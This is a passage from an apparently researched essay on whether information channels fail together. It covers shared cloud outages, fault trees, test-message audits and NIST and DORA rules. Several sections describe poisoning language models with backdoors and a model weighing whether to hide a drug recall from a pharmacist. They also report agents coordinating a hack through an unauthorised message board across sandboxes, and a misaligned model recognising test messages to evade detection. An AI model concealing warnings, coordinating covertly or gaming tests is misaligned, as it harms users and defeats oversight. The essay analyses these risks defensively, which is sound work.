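This makes a shared attack more plausible, because an attacker would not need a separate and much larger supply of pages for each bigger model. If several companies collected the same few hundred documents for training, all their models could learn the same backdoor, even if the companies had never used each other's outputs.

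The experiment differed from a real attack on several companies' models in at least two ways. The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, but a company's crawler might never find an attacker's pages, or its filters might discard them. If an attacker published 1,000 pages, one company might keep 300 of them and another only 50, which would probably be too few for the attack to work. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

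A user would also notice gibberish immediately. The researchers got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with one that made it comply with harmful requests after further training. Both leave the text fluent, as hiding a recall would. But the researchers did not try to make a model omit a particular fact, which could take more or fewer documents.

Later training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, by different amounts depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned documents. Two companies that started with the same poisoned pages, or adapted copies of one poisoned model, could therefore end up with backdoors of different strengths.

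An attacker may not need to influence training at all, since an input designed to mislead one model sometimes misleads others as well.

### What isolating one person would require

A model can hide a drug recall from everyone who asks about the drug without identifying them. But this affects thousands of pharmacists, and some will hear of the recall by telephone or from a colleague and wonder why their assistants missed it. Hiding it from only one person means fewer people could notice, but each model has to recognise her.

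The pharmacist uses her hospital address with her work assistant and a different address with her private one. Both models could still identify her without linking the accounts if each had the same identifying detail, such as her full name in a signature. The student models that Dubiński and colleagues studied, which switched to French in response to certain names, are a crude example of behaviour that depends on a name. They also switched for 20.2% of prompts with women's names that had not appeared in their teacher model's training. However, a web search made without logging in might contain nothing that identifies her.

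The models would also have to act consistently. Suppose that four channels each suppress a warning with probability 0.9, independently of each other. The chance that she misses a given warning is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

and the chance that she misses all of ten warnings is 0.66¹⁰, or about 1.5%. If the four channels run on copies of one model and always make the same choice, the figures rise to 90% and 35%. A shared model therefore makes lasting isolation much more feasible, but even then a small rate of slips adds up. Concealing one recall is far easier than keeping someone uninformed for a year.

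Copies of a model might make the same choice without any contact, because they have the same weights and face the same message. But the rest of their input will often differ, since each sees different mail and earlier conversations. A model with an aim of its own also could not be sure what the others would do. If one channel delivers the recall, the pharmacist learns of it and may ask why the others didn't deliver it. Suppose exposure would harm the model's aim nine times as much as successful concealment would help it. Hiding the recall would then be worth the risk only if the model were more than 90% confident that all the other channels would hide it too.

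Agents could remove that uncertainty by communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board in July, although they were in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them. This involved one company's agents in one test, so it is not evidence that assistants from rival providers could find each other or would cooperate.

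### Separate instructions, data and monitoring

Providers that run the same model give it different instructions, which can strongly affect whether a hidden trait appears. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under an instruction saying that the Qwen model was ChatGPT. When they asked the trained model for its favourite animal under the same instruction, up to 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. When the instruction named Qwen instead, 0.9% did.

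By the same reasoning, a flaw might appear in one provider's assistant and stay dormant in another's. A provider that tests a model under its own instructions can therefore miss a flaw that appears under another provider's. But the result comes from traits learned through numbers, and a backdoor from poisoned documents may depend less on the instructions.

Separate data is a stronger obstacle to recognising someone across services. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger models, never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. If so, Siri's model cannot build a profile of the pharmacist over time on those servers or pass one to Gmail's model. But a fixed trigger, such as a name, needs no stored profile. The privacy guarantee may also make it harder for Apple to notice that Siri has left something out for one particular user.

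A model that suppressed messages at several providers would have to escape each one's monitoring, and one alert employee could expose it. How much this protects users depends on how different the monitoring is. Dung and Mai similarly argue that layering safety techniques on one AI system helps only to the extent that the techniques don't fail together. If two providers both use copies of the model behind their assistants to check the assistants' work, both checks may have the same blind spot. Christiano also worries that people will have to automate the detection of influence-seeking systems, and that the detectors will then be subject to the same pressures. Human reviewers, complaints from senders and comparisons between services are harder for one flaw to defeat.

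These obstacles make it unlikely that current models could keep a chosen person isolated for long across separately run services. They offer less protection against a flaw that hides one topic from everybody, because such a flaw does not depend on recognition or contact. None of the works discussed above describes a real case of models isolating someone across providers, but none set out to look for one, so this is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

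## What have failures of shared cloud and security suppliers shown?

When a shared supplier fails, services from several companies often stop together, including some whose users did not know the service depended on that supplier. Services with other suppliers have usually kept working. Keeping a second channel has therefore been fairly good advice for outages, provided that the second channel has different suppliers.

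### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, people around the world lost access to their Exchange Online mailboxes. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about online services, received reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour, according to an Associated Press article on KSL. British police could not receive crime reports online and asked people with urgent requests to phone. A Manchester judge sent jurors home. The National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions could be delayed because doctors might be unable to email them to pharmacies. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) adds that some British hospitals cancelled operations and that the outage affected urgent cancer referrals.

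According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft said that a fix it first deployed in July, four months before the outage, had introduced a defect into its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as Exchange Online. Under certain loads, too many tasks on a server waited for the same resource, until the server stopped responding. Microsoft had released the fix gradually over several weeks, and it caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker hardware than the live service, and newer machines with more processor cores were the most susceptible.

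Two ordinary events then exposed it. An unrelated problem the day before had left nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity offline. And about 15 hours before the outage, Teams had moved its traffic from another gateway to the one that also served Exchange Online. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, described the two gateways as "independent and heterogeneous", according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). But the move added Teams' load to the gateway serving Exchange Online, so the two gateways were less separate in use than in design.

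When North American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to fail, and Microsoft's systems redirected requests from the failed servers to those still working. If the load spreads evenly, losing half the servers doubles the load on the rest, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Barriers between parts of the network should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them. The beta-factor model does not describe this kind of outage well, because each server failure made the next one more likely.

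Microsoft took three hours to establish that the main problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). When engineers restarted servers, they met a backlog of requests and failed again. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and return it to service. Exchange Online was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes.

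The outage also affected products from Microsoft's competitors. Claude and ChatGPT can read a user's Microsoft mailbox through connectors, which let an assistant search another company's service. The Cyprus Mail reported on the first day that Anthropic attributed its connector's problems to "an upstream provider" and that OpenAI warned its Microsoft tools might not work. The status notices ITWeb describes from both companies concern only the connectors, which suggests that the models kept running. Siegler, the columnist with three assistants on one inbox, could not have reached that mail through any of them if Microsoft had hosted it.

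Early reports also listed Teams and Copilot as affected. Microsoft later said that both had stayed largely accessible, apart from features that needed Exchange Online, and that Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Downdetector's figures for the first afternoon fit this account, with more than 97,000 reports about Outlook and about 4,500 about Teams. A hospital that used Teams as the backup for its email would mostly have been able to keep communicating. But email and Teams had failed together in September 2025, when Microsoft's filter flagged harmless links in both.

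Exchange Online queued messages and delivered them late without losing any, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). It normally retries delivery for 24 hours, but Microsoft extended the period to 48 during the outage. Without the extension, some messages might have gone back to their senders as undeliverable.

Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide up gateway capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to failures. These repairs should limit the damage from another overload, but the next dormant defect may spread in some other way. Windows Central therefore seems too optimistic in concluding that similar outages should not happen again if Microsoft completes the repairs.

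### Did the AI services fail together on 3 September 2026?

Ten weeks earlier, several AI services had trouble on the same morning. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* reports that complaints about all four assistants rose within roughly the same half-hour. The companies' own records show a less clear pattern.

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
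|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26, the first notice | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
| Gemini | No confirmed outage | None | Trouble with newly created access keys for developers |

Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, but ChatGPT's routing error began more than an hour later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times for ChatGPT, Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives those for Grok, and Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) gives the time of Claude's first notice.

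The Claude and Grok outages may well have shared a cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage, and *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to Colossus AI data center* (Çakmak, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to use the company's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. However, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1 jer nije mogao riješiti probleme*, Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 while Grok uses two newer sites. If so, a fault inside one building would have affected only one of the two services, although a shared power or network failure could have affected both. Anthropic has not said whether Memphis was involved. Claude's failure was also partial, since Anthropic's list of affected models included its Mythos, Fable and Opus lines but no Sonnet.

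A problem in Memphis would not explain ChatGPT's outage. Some people suspected Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects other companies' websites, but Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември* quotes a Cloudflare spokesman denying any significant fault. Users locked out of Claude may also have moved to ChatGPT and added to its load, though OpenAI did not mention this. Some other services failed because they depended on these models. The programming tool Cursor, for example, used Grok and Claude, so counting its outage as an independent failure would count the same trouble twice.

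Coincidence is less far-fetched than it sounds. A monitoring service that ITWeb cites estimated OpenAI's uptime at 98.31% over 90 days, which leaves trouble of some kind 1.69% of the time. If three services each had trouble that often, independently and at evenly spread times, they would all be in trouble together for

0.0169³ × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.04 hours

or about two and a half minutes a year. But companies change their software mostly during working hours, when use is also heaviest. If all the trouble fell within the same 40 hours of each week, the figure would rise to about 45 minutes a year. As with Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, services fail together more often if some hours are riskier than others. On 3 September the three overlapped for at least 34 minutes. That is unusual enough to justify looking for a common cause, but too weak to establish one.

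In an earlier case with a clear common cause, a fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT, Claude and the social network X hard to reach on 18 November 2025. A database change had doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection model. The file then exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed software that carried customers' traffic. The trouble began at about 11:20 UTC, and Cloudflare had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. ChatGPT and Claude ran on different models, but people reached both through Cloudflare's network.

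The same oversized file caused outages at some websites and mistaken blocking at others. Some customers used an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites with rules against bots could then block real people.

### Search and messaging services that fell with their suppliers

The clearest case in search is the Bing outage of 23 May 2024. Bing failed to return results for several hours, mainly during the European morning, and Microsoft did not publish a detailed cause. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia licensed Bing's results, so they failed too, as did the web search functions of Copilot and ChatGPT. ChatGPT could still answer from its training, but it could not look up a recall issued that morning. Someone who had moved from Bing to DuckDuckGo as a precaution would still have had no results that day unless they also used Google, which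 kept working, or another service with its own index.

Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit, went down with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025. Two copies of an AWS program were updating the internet addresses of a database called DynamoDB. One copy ran late and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address in AWS's large Virginia region. Engineers restored it in under three hours, but services that depended on it took much longer to recover, and the whole incident lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Signal's encryption prevents server operators from reading messages, but the app can't deliver them when the servers are down. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, argued afterwards that only a few companies offer infrastructure on the scale such a service needs.

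Nine days later, an error in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, disrupted Microsoft 365 for more than eight hours, according to Microsoft's incident notice *MO1181369* (2025). Because the two clouds failed on different days, they could still have backed each other up. A hospital with its email at Microsoft and its staff chat on AWS could have lost one service in each outage, but would still have had the other.

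A service can also depend on its supplier's supplier. On 12 June 2025, Google's cloud failed in every region because code added two weeks earlier to check customers' quotas could not handle blank fields. When someone entered a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program that approves requests crashed everywhere. Most regions recovered within about three hours. In one large region, the restarting servers overloaded the database they all needed, much as happened at Microsoft in 2026.

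The failure interrupted Gmail, Spotify and Discord. It also disrupted Cloudflare, because a data store that many Cloudflare products used ran partly on Google's cloud. For about two and a half hours, some companies' employees could not log in through Cloudflare's access service, even if their employers bought nothing from Google. Cloudflare kept answering basic address lookups and serving stored copies of web pages. The hospital pharmacist could not have found this dependency by listing her suppliers, or even their cloud providers, unless Cloudflare had disclosed where it kept that data.

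### How concentrated is the cloud market?

Three companies took 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. AWS took 26% of the $167.7 billion spent, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Over the previous year, AWS's share fell by three percentage points, Microsoft's fell by one and Google's rose by three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

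If two providers each chose a cloud at random, in proportion to these shares, they would pick the same one of the three about 13% of the time, compared with 14% a year earlier. This estimate uses the same sum of squares as the earlier one for mail hosts. It is rough, because real choices are not random and the shares measure money instead of users. The shares also cover only rented infrastructure, so they leave out finished products such as Gmail and Exchange Online, which Google and Microsoft run on their own computers.

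AI companies now appear in these tables as sellers. Synergy puts SpaceX's AI business at about 3% of the market and Anthropic at 2%. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX and sells access to its models to other companies, so an indirect customer may depend on a data center in Memphis without knowing it.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Security suppliers pose a particular problem because their software needs deep access to a computer and frequent updates. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a new file describing what its attack-detection program should look for. The file made the program look for a 21st piece of information where only 20 existed, so it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

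CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had received it kept crashing on startup, and staff often had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The update still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were organisations that other people depended on. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

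Macs and Linux computers running CrowdStrike's program kept working, as did Windows computers without it. Staff on a hospital ward with a few of these computers could have kept reading their email on them, as long as the email servers were running.

A few hours earlier, an unrelated error in one of Azure's American regions had disrupted Microsoft 365 and some airlines. The two failures overlapped in time, and both involved Microsoft's products and affected airlines. Many early reports treated them as a single Microsoft outage.

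### The debate over software monoculture

Security researchers had argued about this kind of dependence for two decades. In *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), Dan Geer and six colleagues warned that almost all desktop computers ran Microsoft's operating system and so had the same weaknesses. An attacker who found one weakness could write a single program that infected a machine and used it to attack others. They also argued that the market would not correct this, because Microsoft tied its products together so closely that customers found it hard to leave. They wanted governments to treat the risk as both a competition problem and a security problem.

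The report's publisher was partisan, a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft in competition cases, but recent events supported the report's technical argument. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's database software, had infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, too quickly for any administrator to respond.

One reply is that a large supplier can afford more security staff and so repairs flaws faster. Suppose that a large supplier has six serious flaws a year and fixes each in two days, which leaves its customers exposed for 12 days. Two smaller suppliers also have six flaws each but need ten days to fix one, so each leaves its own customers exposed for 60 days. If those periods are independent, both systems are exposed at once for

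60 × 60 / 365 ≈ 10 days

The diverse pair is barely better by this measure, and a slight tendency for flaws to coincide would remove its advantage.

Slammer shows a weakness in this reply, because Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier and many customers had not installed it. The reply is stronger for today's hosted services, where the supplier installs the fix itself. But that central control also spreads mistakes quickly. CrowdStrike's file and Google's policy both reached machines around the world before anyone saw their effects. Gradual release helps, and CrowdStrike later adopted it for such files. However, Microsoft released its July 2026 fix gradually, and the defect still went unnoticed.

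Critics also objected that running several systems costs money and adds weak points. Staff have to learn, configure and update each one, and may do so less well. Even without such mistakes, using two systems makes it less likely that every computer is exposed but more likely that some are. Suppose each of two operating systems has a 5% chance of a newly exploitable flaw in a given month, independently of the other. A hospital that runs one system everywhere has a 5% chance that all its computers are exposed. If it runs each system on half its computers, that chance falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least half are exposed rises from 5% to 9.75%. The average number of exposed computers stays the same.

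Whether the hospital should mix systems depends on which risk it wants to reduce. A thief who wants patient records needs only one way in, and a second system gives him another to try. But mixing is much safer if the aim is for staff to have some computer that can still receive a warning. The critics' objection therefore applies mainly to theft, although the cost of mixing also matters for the pharmacist's problem.

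In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Ken Birman and Fred Schneider proposed a compromise in which an organisation runs one well-managed system everywhere but makes the copies differ automatically, for example by having each computer arrange its memory randomly. An attack that relies on finding something at a particular memory address then fails on most machines. This keeps the savings of a single system and blocks many worms, but it doesn't protect against a faulty update or a mistake in what the program is meant to do, because every copy still follows the same logic.

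### How far the comparison extends to AI models

Like CrowdStrike's customers, providers that use the same hosted AI model can all be affected by a bad update at once. The economic argument also applies, since a small provider that trains its own model to avoid sharing may end up with a worse one. Birman and Schneider's compromise is harder to copy. Companies already give the same model different instructions, which sometimes change whether a hidden trait appears. But nobody has shown that this protects against errors as reliably as randomised memory protects against certain attacks.

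Choosing a different supplier also protects less against AI errors than against outages. Google Search kept working during Bing's May 2024 outage because it did not depend on Bing's servers. But models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, even when they have no known supplier in common. The outage record would therefore lead us to underestimate how often two assistants omit the same recall.

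The largest difference is that people notice outages, which puts pressure on the supplier to fix them. Tens of thousands of complaints reached Downdetector on the first afternoon of the Microsoft outage, police told the public to phone, and Microsoft halted other software releases to work on the repair. A silent error does not create this pressure. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a fault that left a Microsoft security product with incomplete data for nine months, so attackers might have acted without setting off its alerts. Microsoft fixed the fault on 30 November 2025 and told customers the following March. The product was running throughout, and the article suggests that Microsoft either had too little monitoring or did not act on what it showed.

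Mistaken blocking lies somewhere between these two cases. The faulty rule that quarantined genuine mail in February 2026 affected Exchange Online for more than seven days, according to the dates in Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), compared with one day for the November outage. Administrators could check a quarantine list, but there may be no such list of items that an assistant leaves out of a summary.

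Outages and omissions by a model also have different consequences after the supplier fixes them. After the November outage, Exchange Online delivered the messages it had queued, so a recall sent on the 12th would still have reached the pharmacist, though late. She also knew which day's mail to check for anything urgent. When a company corrects a model that has been omitting recalls, the correction applies only to future answers, and people who asked last month don't learn from it what their answers left out.

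## How can someone check whether their channels are independent?

An organisation can find many of the suppliers its channels share by checking public records and asking directly. It can then send a few hundred test messages to see whether the channels often miss the same items. No practical number of tests can rule out a failure that is very rare or that someone has aimed at a single subject.

A small local newsroom might have five channels: a newsdesk mailbox and a tips mailbox at different mail providers, a messaging app, and two search services. The editors want to be sure they hear when the water company tells residents to boil their tap water. The company emails these notices to both mailboxes and posts them on its website, and residents usually pass them on through the app.

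### Listing the suppliers

The editors first look up the MX records of their two mail domains with a free online tool. The newsdesk's record points to Filter F, a filtering vendor, while the record for the tips address points to the second mail provider instead. An MX record shows only where mail arrives first, so an editor also opens the full headers of a message that reached the tips mailbox. The headers show that the second provider passed the message through Filter F's servers before delivering it.

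Companies that sell to businesses often publish a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' personal data for them. Cloud providers and AI companies tend to appear on it. A vendor that only supplies a blocklist may not, because it doesn't handle customers' data. The developer of an open model won't appear either if the provider runs the model on its own servers. Search services sometimes name their index on their help pages. Both search services in this example use Index X.

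The editors have to ask their providers about the rest, and the questions need to be more specific than "Do you use AI?" The editors could ask which companies' software can block, hide or reorder an item before staff see it, which model and version that software runs on, and whether the provider will announce changes.

Until a supplier answers, the newsroom should treat an unknown component as shared. This will often be too pessimistic, since the large providers use models from several companies. But wrongly assuming that two models are the same costs the newsroom only some extra emails to suppliers, while wrongly assuming that they differ could leave it without a backup. Here is the newsroom's list after a first round of research:

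| Layer | Newsdesk mail | Tips mail | Messaging app | Search 1 | Search 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtering vendor | Filter F | Filter F | none | none | none |
| Company that runs the service | Host 1 | Host 2 | App company | Search company 1 | Search company 2 |
| Search index | none | none | none | Index X | Index X |
| Model that blocks or ranks items | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

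### Finding the smallest groups of failures

A fault tree starts with an event that people want to avoid and works backwards to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Each tree covers one event, in this case the newsroom missing a boil-water notice on all five channels.

A channel misses the notice if any one of its own components fails:

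- Newsdesk mail: F or H1 or M
- Tips mail: F or H2 or M
- Messaging app: A or M
- Search 1: X or R1 or M
- Search 2: X or R2 or M

F means Filter F blocks the notice. H1 and H2 mean the hosts' own junk filters misfile it. A means the app loses or hides the message. X means the index lacks the water company's page. R1 and R2 mean the two search companies rank the page too low for anyone to find. M means the unknown model, which we assume all five products use, misjudges the notice.

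The newsroom misses the notice only if all five lines are true at once. Engineers call a group of failures that can cause this a cut set. A cut set is minimal if preventing any one of its failures would let the notice through at least one channel. M appears in every line, so it is a minimal cut set by itself, which makes it a single point of failure.

Suppose the app company replies that no model sorts or hides incoming messages. The third line becomes just "A", so M alone can no longer stop everything. The table lists the minimal cut sets that remain. Its last column assumes that each failure affects one notice in 100 and that the failures are independent.

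| Minimal cut set | Size | Chance for a given notice |
|---|---|---|
| A, M | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A, F, X | 3 | 1 in a million |
| A, F, R1, R2 | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| A, H1, H2, X | 4 | 1 in 100 million |
| A, H1, H2, R1, R2 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |

One answered email has lowered the estimated risk from about one in 100 to about one in 10,000. The pair A and M accounts for about 99% of the remaining risk, so the editors should next ask the mail and search companies about their models. Even if all those models differ, three failures are enough to defeat the five channels, because the two mailboxes share a filter and the two search services share an index.

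A is in every set because the app is the only channel that shares nothing with the others. If the newsroom dropped the app to save money, the unknown model would again be a single point of failure.

The true risk may be higher, because some notices are hard for every filter to classify. The editors can add "the notice looks like phishing" to the tree as a separate cause, or apply a beta factor to similar components. They should also add the water company's outgoing mail system, since both emails pass through it.

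Outages need a separate tree, which may have different weak points. If the editors use all five services on office computers, the office broadband line is a single point of failure. It no longer is if reporters have the app on phones with mobile data.

Some of these dependencies are easier to find by switching things off. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute, includes an optional control in which an organisation deliberately disrupts its own systems, because this can reveal unexpected dependencies. The newsroom could unplug its router for half an hour on a quiet afternoon and try to work from phones. Staff might discover that logging in to the tips mailbox requires a code sent to the newsdesk mailbox, so someone locked out of the newsdesk account would lose access to both.

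A tree for five channels can be drawn by hand, but a cloud company may have thousands of components. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (2014) proposes software that collects data on what redundant systems depend on and checks for shared parts before anything fails. According to course slides on *Heading off Correlated Failures*, an exact search for the minimal sets is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large system. The alternative is to simulate random failures many times and note which combinations stop everything, which is quicker but can miss rare combinations.

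The same design partly addresses the problem of suppliers that keep their own suppliers secret. It uses a cryptographic method that lets two companies learn how many components their lists share without showing each other the lists. That would help a customer with enough influence to make both companies take part, which a small newsroom doesn't have. The count also treats all components alike, so an overlap of 12 could be 12 minor programs or could include the spam filter.

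### Sending test messages

A newsroom can use a supplier list to see which channels could fail together, then send test messages to measure how often they do. A helper outside the organisation sends each test item to both mailboxes and the app, from accounts the newsroom has never written to, and posts it on a small website. The items should be true and harmless, such as a change in a library's opening hours, because an invented water warning could spread. Some should include features of real warnings that can trigger filters, such as an attachment or an urgent subject line.

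The editors agree in advance what counts as a miss. For mail, a miss could be any item that doesn't reach the inbox within an hour. They also note whether the item disappeared or went to junk, quarantine or another tab, and whether the assistant's summary includes the main fact. To test search, they search for the subject a few days later without using the item's exact words. They don't reply to test messages or mark them as safe, since that might make a filter more likely to let through later messages from the same sender.

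Saving the original messages and summaries as well as the scores is useful in case the scoring turns out to be wrong. Chen measured how often 67 AI models all failed on the same problem. He first used a marking program that looked for the first letter of an answer, and it got one wordy model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. Because he had saved the answers, he could mark them again without paying for new ones.

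Here are invented results for 300 items:

| Channels | Items missed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Newsdesk mail | 9 | 3% |
| Tips mail | 12 | 4% |
| Both mailboxes | 6 | 2% |
| Search 1 | 30 | 10% |
| Search 2 | 36 | 12% |
| Both search services | 24 | 8% |
| Messaging app | 3 | 1% |
| All five | 0 | 0% |

If the mailboxes failed independently, both would miss the same item about 0.36 times in 300 tests (300 × 0.03 × 0.04). They did so six times, about 17 times the expected number. If the two search services failed independently, both would miss the same item 3.6 times, but they did so 24 times. A few hundred tests are therefore enough to detect strong dependence between two channels, although six joint misses give only a rough estimate of the rate. The 95% interval for the mailboxes' joint miss rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

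The editors should record every item across all five channels, because pairwise results can't determine how often the whole group fails.

### What a clean record proves

No item in the example defeated all five channels, but this doesn't mean that none ever will. Suppose the true chance of a joint failure is p. The chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

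(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With 300 clean tests, the 95% upper limit is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. (Chen's intervals have a limit at each end and allow 2.5% for each, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 3.7.)

To show that the joint failure rate is below 0.1%, the newsroom needs about 3,000 tests with no joint failures. If one occurs, it needs about 4,740 tests in total, and if two occur, about 6,300.

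From the tests alone, the editors can conclude only that all the channels probably miss the same item less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the rates in the table gives a much lower figure, 0.0016%, because 2% of items reach neither mailbox, 8% appear in neither search service, and the app misses 1%. But that calculation assumes that mail, search and the app fail independently, which is what the editors set out to check.

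Even the 3/n limit assumes that each test gives new information, but a filter may make the same decision on near-identical messages. If the helper produces 3,000 messages by changing the dates in 30 templates, the newsroom may effectively have run only 30 tests, and the limit would be 10%.

### Failures that the tests miss

A rare failure may not occur during testing. If one item in 10,000 defeats all five channels, 3,000 tests have a 74% chance of including no such item.

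Dangerous items may also make up only a small part of the tests. Suppose all the channels lose the same half of urgent notices from unfamiliar senders, but only three of the 3,000 test items are of that kind. There is a one-in-eight chance that all three get through at least one channel, and the newsroom would then report a rate below 0.1%. It can reduce this risk by testing 300 messages of each of ten kinds. The limit for each kind is then 1%, which is weaker but more useful if one of the kinds resembles a boil-water notice.

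Sending more test messages won't reveal a targeted failure unless some of them include the target. If someone hides only messages that name a certain chemical in the water, 3,000 notices about libraries will all arrive. The editors can include the companies and subjects they report on, but they can't list every possible trigger. An attacker who learns the helper's address can also let messages to it through. A misaligned model might also let the test messages through if it recognised them by their regular timing or repetitive wording.

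Using several helpers and varied wording makes the tests harder to recognise. The newsroom could also ask to join the water company's routine drills, which would test the real sender's address and mail system. The drills would still not trigger a failure that depends on the contents of a real warning.

### When a provider changes its model

Tests run before a change of model are evidence about the old model. The newsroom can't apply a 0.1% limit from those tests to the new model without assuming that the two behave alike.

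This makes very low limits hard to reach. Three thousand messages in a week could look like a spam campaign, so the helper might send ten a day, which would take 300 days. A provider could replace its filter several times in that period and might not announce it.

A smaller set of saved items can still detect large changes. If a new version loses 5% of messages of the kinds in the set, there is about a 95% chance that it will lose at least one of 60 different items, by the same 3/n rule. The newsroom could send these items every month and after each announced change, altering the details each time. When Microsoft's filter began marking genuine mail from Gmail accounts as spam in April 2025, a few items sent from Gmail would probably have revealed it. The monthly test would not detect a rise in losses from 0.1% to 0.3%, even though that triples the risk.

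The supplier list also goes out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) argues that an audit done before a system goes into use can't find problems that later updates introduce, and proposes a new check at each important change. If Search 2 moves to another index, for example, the editors only need to change its line in the tree, and they can work out the new cut sets in a few minutes.

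### What American and European rules require

NIST wrote its SP 800-53 catalogue mainly for US federal agencies, though other organisations use it too. Control CP-8 requires an alternate telecommunications service that can take over when the main one is unavailable. An earlier wording, preserved in Open Security Architecture's *CP-08 Telecommunications Services*, called for alternates that "do not share a single point of failure" with the main service. Under the current text, organisations need only "reduce the likelihood" of sharing one. Open Security Architecture lists this part of the control under NIST's moderate and high baselines, the requirements for systems whose failure would do serious harm.

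The newer wording is easier to satisfy and probably more realistic, since few customers could prove that two services share nothing. NIST explains the requirement in terms of shared physical lines and wants providers to be open about which lines they use. Other parts of CP-8 call for using separate providers and testing the alternate service.

CP-8 doesn't mention AI models. NIST includes "errors of omission or commission" among the threats that separate providers should protect against, and a filter that discards a warning makes an error of omission. But NIST suggests sharing less infrastructure and increasing geographic distance, and neither changes what a filter blocks. NIST also lets an organisation use a single provider for both services if that provider can keep them far enough apart.

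A different control, CM-8, is closer to the newsroom's supplier list. It requires an inventory of system components, which can include software versions and suppliers. However, NIST assigns centrally managed software to the system on which it is installed, so an AI model on a mail provider's servers would normally belong in the provider's inventory, which the customer may never see.

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how supervisors combined data from these registers to find suppliers on which the whole sector depends. They considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions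 and how easily firms could replace it. A single firm can't do this from its own register because it doesn't know who supplies its competitors.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, two data-centre operators and several telecommunications companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the filtering vendors Proofpoint and Mimecast are not on it. Supervisors can inspect the listed companies and issue recommendations. If serious risks persist, national authorities can make financial firms stop using a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*.

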